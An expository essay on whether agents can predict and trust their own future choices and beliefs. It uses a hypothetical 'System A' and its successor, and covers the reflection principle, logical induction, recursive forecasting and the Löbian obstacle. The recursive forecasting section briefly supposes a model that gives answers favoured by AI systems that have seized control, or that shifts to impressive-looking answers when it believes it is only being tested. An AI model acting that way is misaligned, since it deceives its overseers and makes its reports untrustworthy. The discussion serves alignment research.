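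If a decision-maker has a deadline *T*, one can always predict its decision by simulating it until time runs out. Lloyd asks whether a general method could always make the prediction within *T*. Suppose a table has a row for every decision-maker and a column for every problem, and each cell holds that decision-maker's answer to that problem. Decision-makers and problems are both numbered, so each decision-maker has a cell on the diagonal, which holds its answer to the problem with its own number.

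Suppose some method could fill in any cell within time *T*. A new decision-maker, *g*, could use that method to find the answer in the diagonal cell for whatever number it receives, then give the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so *g* would also finish within *T* and would have its own row. But when *g* receives its own number, its answer must be the opposite of the one recorded in its own diagonal cell, which is a contradiction. So every general method must sometimes take longer than *T*. Lloyd adapts this argument from a 1965 proof by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who showed that *g* needs at most about the square of *T*, so the prediction is slow but still possible.

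Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". This is true of step-by-step simulation, which has to do all the original work and also keep track of it. Lloyd also claims that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much work as making it, but his theorem doesn't establish this. He proves that no single method is fast for every decision-maker, which is compatible with fast predictions for nearly all the decisions anyone cares about. For example, a program that spends an hour adding zeros and then answers "yes" is easy to predict by reading its code.

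Lloyd's own example also shows the difference. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order. She relied on a pattern she had noticed rather than a simulation of his brain, and Lloyd could have used the same pattern.

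A could similarly forecast its mid-December decision from its record. If it has dropped seven of its last ten slow projects after a mediocre trial, forecasting a 70% chance that it will drop this one takes almost no effort. But A can't count on having a shortcut that is certain to give the right answer whenever the decision depends on reasoning it has not yet done.

### Two devices that question each other

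A related result by the physicist David Wolpert does not depend on computing time. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats observation, prediction and memory as the same kind of process, in which a physical device has a setting that fixes its question and a reading that gives its answer. The device is part of the universe it makes inferences about. It can infer something only if it has settings that guarantee correct answers to the relevant yes-or-no questions.

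Two such devices cannot each infer the other if their settings are independent, meaning that any setting of one can occur with any setting of the other. If the first device is set to the question "Will the second device's reading be yes?" and the second to "Will the first device's reading be no?", the first is right only if the readings agree, and the second only if they differ. As in matching pennies, exactly one of them is right in each round, however powerful both are, so their success rates on these questions add up to 100%.

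A stronger form of inference doesn't need the independence assumption. One device *strongly infers* another if, for every question the other could face, the first has a setting that ensures both that the other faces that question and that the first correctly reports the other's answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states that no two devices can strongly infer each other. Wolpert compares a device that can strongly infer every other device to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other computer's program, and shows that no universe can contain more than one such device.

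Like Lewis and Richardson, the results allow one-way inference, so B's newer version might predict A perfectly as long as A cannot also predict it perfectly. The results also apply only to guaranteed correctness, so two rivals with settled habits could each predict the other correctly 95% of the time on ordinary questions. Much of the practical value of self-prediction also lies in probabilities short of certainty, but some philosophers argue that an agent cannot have even these about its own choice while it is deciding.

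### Probabilities for one's own options

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent cannot rationally assign credences to its own options, a thesis they summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Other people may assign such credences, and so may the agent before or after deliberating. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) distinguishes this thesis from a weaker claim, that full information about a free agent will not always be enough to predict its action, even if it does not choose at random. The diagonal argument supports the weaker claim for agents who can learn of the prediction, but it gives no reason to forbid an agent's credences about its own options.

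Spohn's best-known argument concerns betting, a traditional way to measure credence. If someone will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, their credence in rain is about 0.7. Suppose white wine is worth 20 cents more to a diner than red, and she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if she orders red. At any price below 80 cents, she does best to buy the ticket, order red and collect the dollar. The 80 cents measures how weak her preference for white is, not how likely she was to order red, since she would have ordered white without the ticket.

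The odds of the bet make no difference to her either. One ticket costs 10 cents and pays 40 cents, and another costs $5 and pays $5.30. If they were bets on rain, the first would be worth buying at any credence above 0.25 and the second only above about 0.94. As bets on her own order, each gives her a profit of 30 cents if she orders red, so they are equally attractive. Spohn inferred that she has no credence for such bets to measure. In his version of the argument, Levi assumes that the agent uses her credences to set fair betting rates, and shows that the rate must then be 1 for the option she prefers and 0 for the other.

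Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, blames the use of bets to measure credence. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If someone offered him a million dollars for doing so, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about the money. The bet changes the credence it is supposed to measure, but he had that credence before anyone offered the bet. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who worked out the mathematics of Spohn's argument in 2002, also defended self-prediction against it.

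Hájek's reply succeeds if a credence is a state of mind that betting usually reveals, but not if it is just a willingness to bet, as in the account that derives from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) therefore calls much of the dispute terminological. The thesis holds in a strict version of Ramsey's model but fails in a trivial extension of it. A developer could settle this part of the dispute for an AI system by deciding whether the system's internal probabilities, or only its bets, count as credences.

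Levi had a further argument that doesn't depend on bets. An agent that is certain it will choose rationally must also be certain that it won't take any irrational option. If it counts an option as available only when it thinks it might take it, then all its available options are rational, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Hájek denies that a rational agent must be certain of its own rationality. Even if it were, it might not yet know *which* option is rational, and the purpose of deliberation is to find out. This uncertainty is computational, and an agent without it would have no need to deliberate. Hájek also objects to Levi's use of "available", because a diner who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white.

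Spohn also argued that these probabilities have no use, because an agent picks the act whose results it likes best. This is true of many decisions, but not when someone else's behavior depends on what the agent is likely to do, as when B profits from copying A. Brian Skyrms models deliberation in such cases. The agent starts with credences about which option it will choose, uses them to calculate expected utilities, and shifts credence towards options that look better than its current mixture of options, repeating these steps until the credences settle.

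Suppose A deliberates by revising its credences about its own choice. It starts with a credence of 0.7 that it will choose data, and B anticipates A's inclinations well enough to work on data with the same probability. Architecture then has the higher expected utility, so A shifts towards it. Once A's credence in choosing data falls below one half, data looks better and A shifts back. If the shifts are small enough, A settles at one half, the fixed point of matching pennies.

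Forbidding such credences would also rule out credences about events that depend on the agent's choice. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq, then he can't have a credence that she will worry without having one about his own choice. Similarly, when planning its computing budget, A could not estimate how likely the January version is to need the data-processing machines, since that depends on whether A stays with the data line. Nor could it use evidence from another system that it knows will decide as it does.

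James Joyce, a philosopher who sides with Hájek, holds that deliberating agents have better evidence about their choices than onlookers do. They can draw on their past behavior, as an onlooker could, and also on their present intentions, which can override the record. If A has dropped seven of ten similar projects but has just formed a firm intention to continue this one, it has a reason to put the probability of continuing above 30%. How far above depends on how reliably A carries out its intentions, which A would have to learn from experience.

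Huw Price, who had earlier defended the thesis, later suggested that deliberating agents may have such credences, provided the credences don't guide the decision as they usually would. Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and a deep puzzle behind it, which is how a deliberating agent can take account of evidence about what it is likely to do. A's record gives it a reason to expect that it will quit, but that expectation is a poor reason to quit.

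The case for allowing an agent to have credences about its own choices is stronger than the case against. Most of the objections depend on how one defines credence, whereas a ban would leave gaps for any planner whose forecasts depend on its own choices. But the arguments for allowing these credences mostly involve values between 0 and 1, and complete certainty about one's own choice can cause serious trouble.

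### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10. *Embedded Agency* uses this choice to show what can go wrong when an agent reasons about itself as part of the world.

To compare the bills, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took each one. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome, given that it takes the $10, is

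P(outcome | takes $10) = P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10).

If the agent is already certain that it will take the $5, both parts of the fraction are zero, and 0/0 has no value. Hájek has long argued that conditional probabilities should be treated as basic quantities instead of being defined by this formula, so that they can have values even when the condition has probability zero. But nothing then constrains those values, so "If I took the $10, I would get nothing" fits the agent's other beliefs just as well as "If I took the $10, I would get $10."

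An agent with the first belief compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5. Its prediction about itself comes true, and it sees no evidence against its belief about the $10. The bad choice is a fixed point, and someone checking the agent's self-predictions from outside would find no errors.

Even an agent that uses strict logic and can read the rules of its world may have this problem. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that has access to its own code and the code of a simple universe, where it can take either $5 or $10. The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

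In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. If the program takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, because the program doesn't take the $10. A long enough search would find any proof of the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The program would then take the $5, which would make the sentence true. The program can verify this reasoning, so Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, implies that the sentence is provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5. Searching for longer makes the result worse, because a program that stopped early would have taken the $10 by default.

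This program treats the bills unequally because $10 is its default. A program that searches proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one it finds gets this simple case right. It can still go wrong if someone rewrites the universe's code so that the payoffs are the same but harder to work out. The shortest proof may then be one that avoids analyzing the complicated code and relies on the same circular reasoning.

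No agent can be completely sure that its hardware will work, so it can allow a little uncertainty about what it will do. If the chance of taking the $10 is above zero, the formula gives an answer, but the answer may be a bad one. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it imagines doing so only while malfunctioning. So it keeps going left, even if the right-hand path is better.

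A more promising remedy is to make the agent try every option now and then, which researchers call *epsilon-exploration*. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 will learn that doing so gets it $10. The agent must be unable to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. *Embedded Agency* suggests ensuring this by having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Program C did the same thing to defeat its predictor, but here the method keeps the agent from becoming certain of a bad choice.

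Exploration can also mislead an agent, because it shows what happens when the agent does something unexpectedly. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it and may dismiss it as an anomaly. But if the agent had a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see it in the code and reject the agent. An agent that learned about theft only from its random experiments would therefore overestimate the reward for stealing.

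People don't seem to have this trouble with the $10 bill. Someone who is certain to take it can still see that taking the $5 would leave them with less money, even if they can't imagine why they would do that. *Embedded Agency* uses the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how an agent that knows its own behavior should evaluate the actions it won't take. It does not predict that future AI systems will choose the $5.

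A milder version of the problem can be shown without a theorem. If A is sure that it abandons slow projects after a mediocre trial, it will never start one, or never finish one. It may believe the finished project would have been worth little. Its predictions of its own behavior will all be correct, but its record will contain no evidence about what a finished project would have been worth.

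## What can an agent say now about what it will believe later?

An agent's present credence limits what it can reasonably expect to believe later. System A can apply this limit before it sees any trial results and without knowing what it will decide in mid-December.

### The reflection principle

Suppose A has a credence of 0.6 today that the data line will pay off. A trial result arrives tomorrow, and A knows that a good result will raise its credence to 0.9 and a bad one will lower it to 0.1. If the chance of a good result is *x*, A's average credence tomorrow will be 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), which equals today's 0.6 only if *x* = 0.625. If A thought that a good result was 80% likely, its average credence tomorrow would be 0.74. A would then expect its credence to rise on average without having raised it today, so it should change one of its numbers.

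The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the general rule, the *reflection principle*, in 1984. With Cr<sub>0</sub> for the agent's credence today and Cr<sub>1</sub> for its credence tomorrow, the rule is

Cr<sub>0</sub>(claim | Cr<sub>1</sub>(claim) = *r*) = *r*.

If an agent A learned today that its credence in a claim will be *r* tomorrow, its credence today should become *r*. So today's credence should equal the average of the credences A thinks it may have tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. A can still expect to change its mind, and can even think that its credence will probably rise. For example, if its credence today is 0.6, it can expect a rise to about 0.63 with 95% probability if it also expects a fall to 0.1 with 5% probability.

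Van Fraassen's argument used a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together are certain to lose it money. If A's credence is 0.6 today and A is sure that it will be 0.5 tomorrow, a bookmaker can sell A a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the data line succeeds, then buy it back the next day for 50 cents. A loses 10 cents whether or not the data line succeeds. If A is unsure what its credence will be tomorrow, the bookmaker needs a side bet but can still guarantee a profit.

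### When the later self is a poor guide

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects counterexamples to the reflection principle. The best known comes from the philosopher David Christensen, who imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure they will take LSQ tomorrow knows they will then have this confidence. Under the principle, they should already be 99% confident today that they can fly, which is absurd.

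A bookmaker could still make money from this person by paying them 1 cent today for a ticket that pays out if they fly, then selling it back to them for 99 cents tomorrow. They could avoid the loss by adopting tomorrow's belief now, but they have every reason to think that belief is false. According to Briggs, this Dutch book reveals self-doubt, which is the person's suspicion that their own beliefs are faulty. That suspicion can be well founded, and it doesn't make their present beliefs inconsistent.

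Forgetting causes a similar problem. William Talbott describes a person eating spaghetti who knows that they will later forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Their later credence that they ate spaghetti will be 0.1, but that gives them no reason to doubt now that they are eating it. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics that most of their examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair him.

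Briggs therefore limits the rule to agents who are certain that any evidence they receive will be true and that they will respond to it by adopting the credence they now think it would justify. LSQ breaks the first condition if it gives a person false evidence, and the second if it distorts their reasoning. Forgetting also breaks the second.

Few agents can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a version that allows for error:

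Cr<sub>0</sub>(claim | Cr<sub>1</sub>(claim) = *r*) = *r* − *D<sub>r</sub>*.

Here *D<sub>r</sub>* is the average amount by which a later credence of *r* would exceed what the evidence supports. Suppose a magician offers to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he says. If you learned now that you will be certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 0.95, because the magician is right whenever he knows and half the time when he guesses. *D<sub>r</sub>* is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

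The correction can be much larger when A defers to the January version. Suppose A thinks there is a 2% chance that new evidence will justify a credence of 0.99 in the architecture line, and a separate 8% chance that a flaw in the training data will make the January version equally confident for no good reason. Without the evidence, A's credence in the line is 0.1. If A learns that the January version has a credence of 0.99, there is an 80% chance that the flaw produced it. A's own credence should then be about 0.28 (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.1).

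The formula follows from ordinary probability theory, so A can't use it to work out how likely the flaw is and needs independent evidence. If A doesn't know whether the January version will be too optimistic or too pessimistic, the possible errors may cancel, leaving *D<sub>r</sub>* near zero. A would then obey the original principle while still thinking its successor reasons badly. Briggs regards this as a lucky accident, since A would defer only because it didn't know which way to correct.

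An agent shouldn't dismiss every change of mind it would dislike. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small university who believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, for good reason. Bovens thought she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs disagrees, arguing that if the scientist expects to get sound evidence and respond to it soundly, she should already be less confident. By the same reasoning, if A usually finds good reason to lower its hopes for a project after two weeks of trials, it should start with lower hopes.

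Briggs's own example comes closest to retraining. An agnostic is considering a university where all the professors think it acceptable to choose one's beliefs, and expects to believe in God by the end of the course. Whether the agnostic should move towards that belief now depends on whether they think the course would educate them or damage their judgement. If training changes what the January version counts as good evidence, A faces the same question about that successor, and the reflection principle doesn't answer it.

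### Deferring to a successor that doubts itself

The reflection principle has another difficulty when the later self is unsure of its own credences. Suppose the January version has a certain set of credences but is only 90% sure that it has exactly that set. If A learned what the set was, then by the principle A should be only 90% sure of what it had just learned.

In 2021, Kevin Dorst and his co-authors proposed a weaker rule for single claims: if A learns that the successor's credence is at least *t*, A's own credence should become at least *t*. This rule allows for a cautious successor. Suppose 80% of the claims to which the successor gives 0.7 turn out true, and 20% of those to which it gives 0.3. On learning that the successor's credence is at least 0.7, A can move to 0.8, which satisfies the weaker rule but not van Fraassen's. If instead only 80% of the claims to which the successor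 gives 0.9 turn out true, A would break both rules by moving to 0.8 on learning that the successor gives 0.9.

The full rule is stricter because it applies the same test to the successor's estimate of any quantity. It is as strong as van Fraassen's principle when the successor is certain of its own credences. An agent that satisfies the full rule would rather make any decision with the successor's credences than with its own. A could then use the January version's beliefs to choose which experiments to run, without knowing in advance what those beliefs will be. But A's own goals still determine what counts as a good decision under the rule, so A can trust the successor's beliefs in this sense without trusting its actions.

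### Sentences priced like shares

The examples so far involve agents who receive new evidence, but A may also change its mind just by thinking longer. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of change. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of credences that improve with thought.

"Logical Induction" treats each credence as a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's credence in "the millionth digit of pi is a 7" is 0.1 today, anyone can buy shares in that sentence from the reasoner, or sell shares to it, for 10 cents each. Meanwhile, a slow program proves theorems one by one, and the reasoner tries to set good prices long before the proofs arrive.

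The traders in this market are computer programs that specify each day how much of each share they will buy or sell at any given set of prices. A trader's running time on day *n* may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. Its orders must also change smoothly with the price, so it can't buy heavily at 49.9 cents and sell heavily at 50.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues count an outcome as possible on a given day if it follows from some way of labelling the sentences true or false that fits what the theorem-proving program has established so far. The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader with limited computing power exploits the market. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that meets this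 criterion.

Many good habits of reasoning follow from this requirement. For example, the price of every sentence must settle toward a single value. If a price kept moving between 30 and 60 cents forever, a simple trader could make unlimited money at little risk by buying at 30 and selling at 60 each time. Similarly, if no efficient program can find a pattern in the late digits of pi, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, because traders could profit from any lasting deviation.

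The reasoner can also learn to trust a source whose claims it cannot yet prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one even if he couldn't prove it. If an efficient program produces a sequence of provable sentences, a logical inductor's prices for them approach $1, however long the proofs are. A could similarly come to trust the January version's calculations before it could repeat them, provided it had some way of checking earlier ones.

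Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such prices exist by describing an algorithm that computes them. Each day, the algorithm works out how a trader would respond to every possible set of prices, then looks for prices at which the trader would buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so the trader can't profit. Brouwer's theorem, which Grunberg and Modigliani used for public forecasts, guarantees that these prices exist, because the trader's orders change smoothly with the prices. The algorithm finds them only approximately, but closely enough that the trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, which keeps its total gain below $1. Further steps limit each trader's losses and combine the infinite list of traders into one, so that the same method works against all of them.

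### A sentence about its own price

A reasoner that sets a price for every sentence must also price sentences about its own prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. If the price is below 80 cents, the share is worth $1, so the price was too low. If it is 80 cents or more, the share is worth nothing, so the price was too high. No price is right, just as no published forecast was right for the rival that entered only when the forecast was below one half.

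Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if there is one such sentence for each day, the prices approach 80 cents. Traders buy when the price is clearly below 80 cents and sell when it is clearly above. When the price is very close to 80 cents, no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. To these traders, the price looks 80% likely to fall just below 80 cents, which would make the sentence true, so 80 cents seems a fair price. Over time, the share of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%.

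They also describe the situation from the agent's point of view. A friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80%, so you should expect it to be false. But if you become confident that it is false, your probability drops below 80% and makes it true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will report.

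This works for the same reason as Perdomo's randomised forecasts. The traders' orders have to vary smoothly with the price, so they can't act on the tiny difference between a price just below 80 cents and one just above. Someone with enough time to calculate the day's exact price would know whether that day's sentence was true. Traders with limited computing power can't exploit the reasoner's prices, but each price is still well off the sentence's actual truth value.

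### Trusting one's own later prices

Logical inductors satisfy a version of the reflection principle. Write P<sub>n</sub>(φ) for the price of the sentence φ on day *n*, E<sub>n</sub> for the reasoner's expectation on that day, and *f*(*n*) for some later day. For any efficiently produced sequence of sentences, one for each day,

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≈ E<sub>n</sub>[P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)],

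and the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Today's price is the average price that the reasoner expects later, so it cannot keep predicting that its prices will rise.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that an agent could pass this test without trusting itself. Suppose an agent, A, has a credence of 0.5 that a long calculation will output "yes", and is sure that it will finish the calculation tomorrow and become certain of the wrong answer. Its credence tomorrow is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average is 0.5, as the test requires. But if A learned that it will be certain of "yes", it should conclude that the answer is "no".

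The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that it will later give a sentence a probability above *p*, it would give that sentence a probability of at least *p* now:

P<sub>now</sub>(φ | P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". This is close to the weaker, single-claim rule that Dorst and his co-authors start from. Even if the inductor now assigns a sentence a low probability, learning that it will later be more than 95% confident in that sentence would raise its credence to about 95% or more.

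The rough version is false for sentences about the later price itself. Take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day *f*(*n*) is below 50 cents. If the reasoner learns that the later price will be 50 cents or more, it can conclude that the sentence is false, so its credence should be close to zero. Its present self knows something that its later self won't be able to use. Spohn (2023) states van Fraassen's principle only for claims about the world, which excludes claims about the agent's own credences. Garrabrant and colleagues keep these claims and blur the information about the later price instead. The exact theorem is

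E<sub>n</sub>[1(φ<sub>n</sub>) × Ind(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) > *p*)] ≳ *p* × E<sub>n</sub>[Ind(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) > *p*)].

Here 1(φ<sub>n</sub>) is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. "Ind" is 0 when the later price is at or below *p*, rises steadily to 1 over a short distance above *p*, and then stays there. If it jumped straight from 0 to 1 at *p*, dividing both sides by the second expectation would give the rough version. With the gradual rise, the reasoner learns approximately where its later price will be, but not exactly which side of *p* it falls on. If the reasoner knows only that its later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly one half.

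The theorem supports trust in a successor only if the successor is the same algorithm, run for longer on the same stream of proofs. A's mid-December self might roughly meet that condition if A only spent the two weeks thinking, but the January version has had different training. The guarantees also concern infinite sequences of similar sentences. They don't ensure that the probability assigned to a single sentence on a particular day is sensible, which matters because A makes its mid-December decision only once.

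Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They prove that its errors eventually shrink, but the known bounds on how long this takes are poor. The algorithm finds each day's prices by trying possible sets one by one until one works. It also doesn't choose which questions to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues add that it may not have good beliefs about what would follow if something false were true. An agent in the five-and-ten problem needs such beliefs to judge the actions it won't take.

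### Forecasting the next forecast

In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a proposal for getting useful long-range forecasts from an AI system by using its predictions of its own later beliefs. Arun introduces the proposal in *Recursive forecasting* with an imaginary model called Requiem. In August 2032, Requiem's forecasts for the coming weeks are excellent, but its forecast of the November election reads well and turns out to be poor. During training, Requiem always received its reward soon after it answered, so its developers could check short-range forecasts against events but could score longer-range ones only by how convincing they looked.

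Requiem may be capable of a better election forecast and have no reason to produce one. The proposal is for models that care only about their reward in the near future. It replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short ones:

1. On 7 August, the developers ask the model to predict its September answer to the question in step 2.
2. On 7 September, they ask it to predict the forecast that it will make in October. They use the answer to score the August prediction and train the model on the error.
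3. On 7 October, they ask who will win the election and use the answer to score the September prediction.
4. On 7 November, they score the October forecast against the result.

In theory, a model maximizes its expected score by being honest at every step. Under a proper scoring rule, its best October forecast is its real credence. Suppose that in September the model expects to give the challenger either 0.8 or 0.4 in October, with equal probability. Under squared error, its best prediction of that forecast is the average, 0.6. If the model satisfies the reflection principle, 0.6 is also its September credence that the challenger will win. The same reasoning applies in August. The model doesn't need to know which polls will change its forecast or how a more capable October version will interpret them.

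Arun argues that if the model can foresee a mistake in its later forecast, the later model has a reason to avoid it, assuming it can spot the mistake too. The developers would explain this to the model as part of the setup.

The method closely resembles *temporal difference learning*, an established technique that trains a system's estimate at each moment towards its estimate a moment later. If the model gives 0.55 in August and 0.60 in September, training moves the August estimate part of the way towards 0.60. Temporal difference learning is mainly a way to make a system more capable, whereas Redwood hopes to get honest answers from a model that already forecasts well. Arun suggests the incentive might work fairly well even before any such training, as long as the model believes the developers will carry it out. If the model thinks it is only taking a test, it may go back to giving answers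 that look impressive.

### When the chain goes wrong

The final forecast must be compared with what actually happened. Otherwise, the model could answer 0.5 every month and get a perfect score, because each forecast would match the next. The developers must also be able to learn accurately what happened. If the question is whether AI systems will seize control, the model may expect those systems to control its rewards by then, and give whatever answer they would favour. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for questions that will be settled well before any such takeover.

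Shared biases can build up along the chain. Suppose the model is biased toward optimism and adds 3 percentage points to whatever forecast would score best. If the honest probability is 60%, the October forecast is 63%. In September, the model correctly predicts that October forecast and adds 3 points, giving 66%, and in August it gives 69%. Under squared error, the total bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, Arun calculates that it can grow exponentially. Mistakes from lack of skill needn't build up like this, because a poor October forecast affects the earlier ones only once.

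Briggs's formula would have the August model subtract any bias it expects in September. The scoring instead rewards the August model for matching the September answer, bias included. Arun expects training to remove the bias over time, since each step produces an error the developers can measure. In the example, the August forecast is 3 points too high even as a prediction of the September one. The speed of the correction depends on how strong the bias is at the start and how efficient the training is, and the proposal gives no experimental results on either.

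The forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Arun imagines several AI companies using this method to predict whether their competitors will release new systems cautiously over the next six months. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company sees the forecast, decides it can't risk being the only cautious one, and speeds up too. When the forecast is finally checked, it turns out to be accurate, so training reinforces it, although a forecast of caution might have come true as well.

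Breaking the forecast into shorter steps doesn't prevent this. One possible remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecasts, but Arun thinks such remedies have their own problems and would need adapting. The danger is greater if the model also acts in the world between forecasts, because it can then help bring about what it predicted. Developers could avoid this by using the model only for forecasting, but that would rule out a system like A, which has to do research between its forecasts.

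## Can an agent prove that a successor is safe to build?

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors doesn't cover System A's case, because A must judge one particular successor that was trained differently, and a bad successor could do harm on its first day. A cautious agent might therefore insist on proof that a successor is safe before building it.

### Approving moves that nobody can list

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they trusted it to play for a win because they understood how it searched through possible games. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a mind, often one much like the reasoner's own, whose exact output the reasoner can't predict. A chess program has to do this when it decides whether to think for another minute. It can't already know what it will come up with, because then it wouldn't need the minute, but it needs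 some reason to believe that the extra thought will help it win.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares set out the problem in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that then worked mainly on the mathematics of AI alignment. In their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report*, they argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, violates Vinge's principle. Applied literally, the model would require an agent to work out what each possible successor would do and how good the results would be.

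They therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs, because a proof can cover cases that nobody has listed. A proof that *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* is even for every whole number *n* covers all the numbers without checking each one. Similarly, A could try to prove the statement "whatever the January version does will be safe" without naming any experiments. In this line of work, a successor's actions may appear only inside general statements of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents will base their behavior entirely on proofs, but they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

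### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose A does its reasoning in a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, where "safe" stands for some condition that T can express. The January version will follow the same rule and use the same T. Anyone who trusts T would approve of this successor, and A would like to reach the same verdict inside T:

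1. The January version acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the January version does will be safe.

A can establish line 1 by studying the design, but it can't prove line 2, even though line 2 looks harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb. *Löb's theorem* states that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ.

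The proof uses a sentence, L, that means "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians can write such a sentence by much the same trick that let program C contain its own code.

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves that it proves L. Putting this together with L gives a proof of φ. T can formalise this whole argument, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
2. Now suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Joining the two statements, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
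3. But that is what L means, so T has proved L.
4. T can check this proof too, so it proves that it proves L. With the statement from step 2, this gives φ.

If A's system contained line 2 for every action, it could therefore use Löb's theorem to prove that every action is safe, including deleting all the training data. Taking φ to be "0 = 1" in Löb's theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

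The obstacle is that A would have to trust proofs it hasn't seen. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) relies on the fact that for any particular text, arithmetic proves "if this text is a proof of φ, then φ". If the text is a proof, arithmetic proves φ, and the "if" sentence follows. If it isn't, arithmetic proves that it isn't, and the "if" sentence again follows. A could therefore approve the January version's actions one by one, as each proof arrived. But when A has to decide whether to build the January version, those proofs don't exist yet, and A knows only that there will be some proof.

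*A simple model of the Loebstacle* represents the problem as an endless line of agents, each of which can continue, quit or explode. Quitting has a payoff of 0 and exploding has a payoff of −10. If agent number *n* continues, it gets 2<sup>−*n*</sup> plus the next agent's payoff. Each agent looks for the action with the highest payoff that it can prove in Peano arithmetic. If every agent continues, agent 1's payoff is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which approaches 1.

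Before continuing, agent 1 needs to rule out that agent 2 will explode. Agent 2 can prove that quitting yields 0, so it would explode only if it found a proof that exploding yields at least that much. Since exploding yields −10, such a proof could exist only if Peano arithmetic contradicted itself. Almost all mathematicians are confident that it doesn't, but Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so agent 1 can't complete the argument. It may have to settle for quitting, even though the two agents are nearly identical and neither is flawed.

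### Successors that know less

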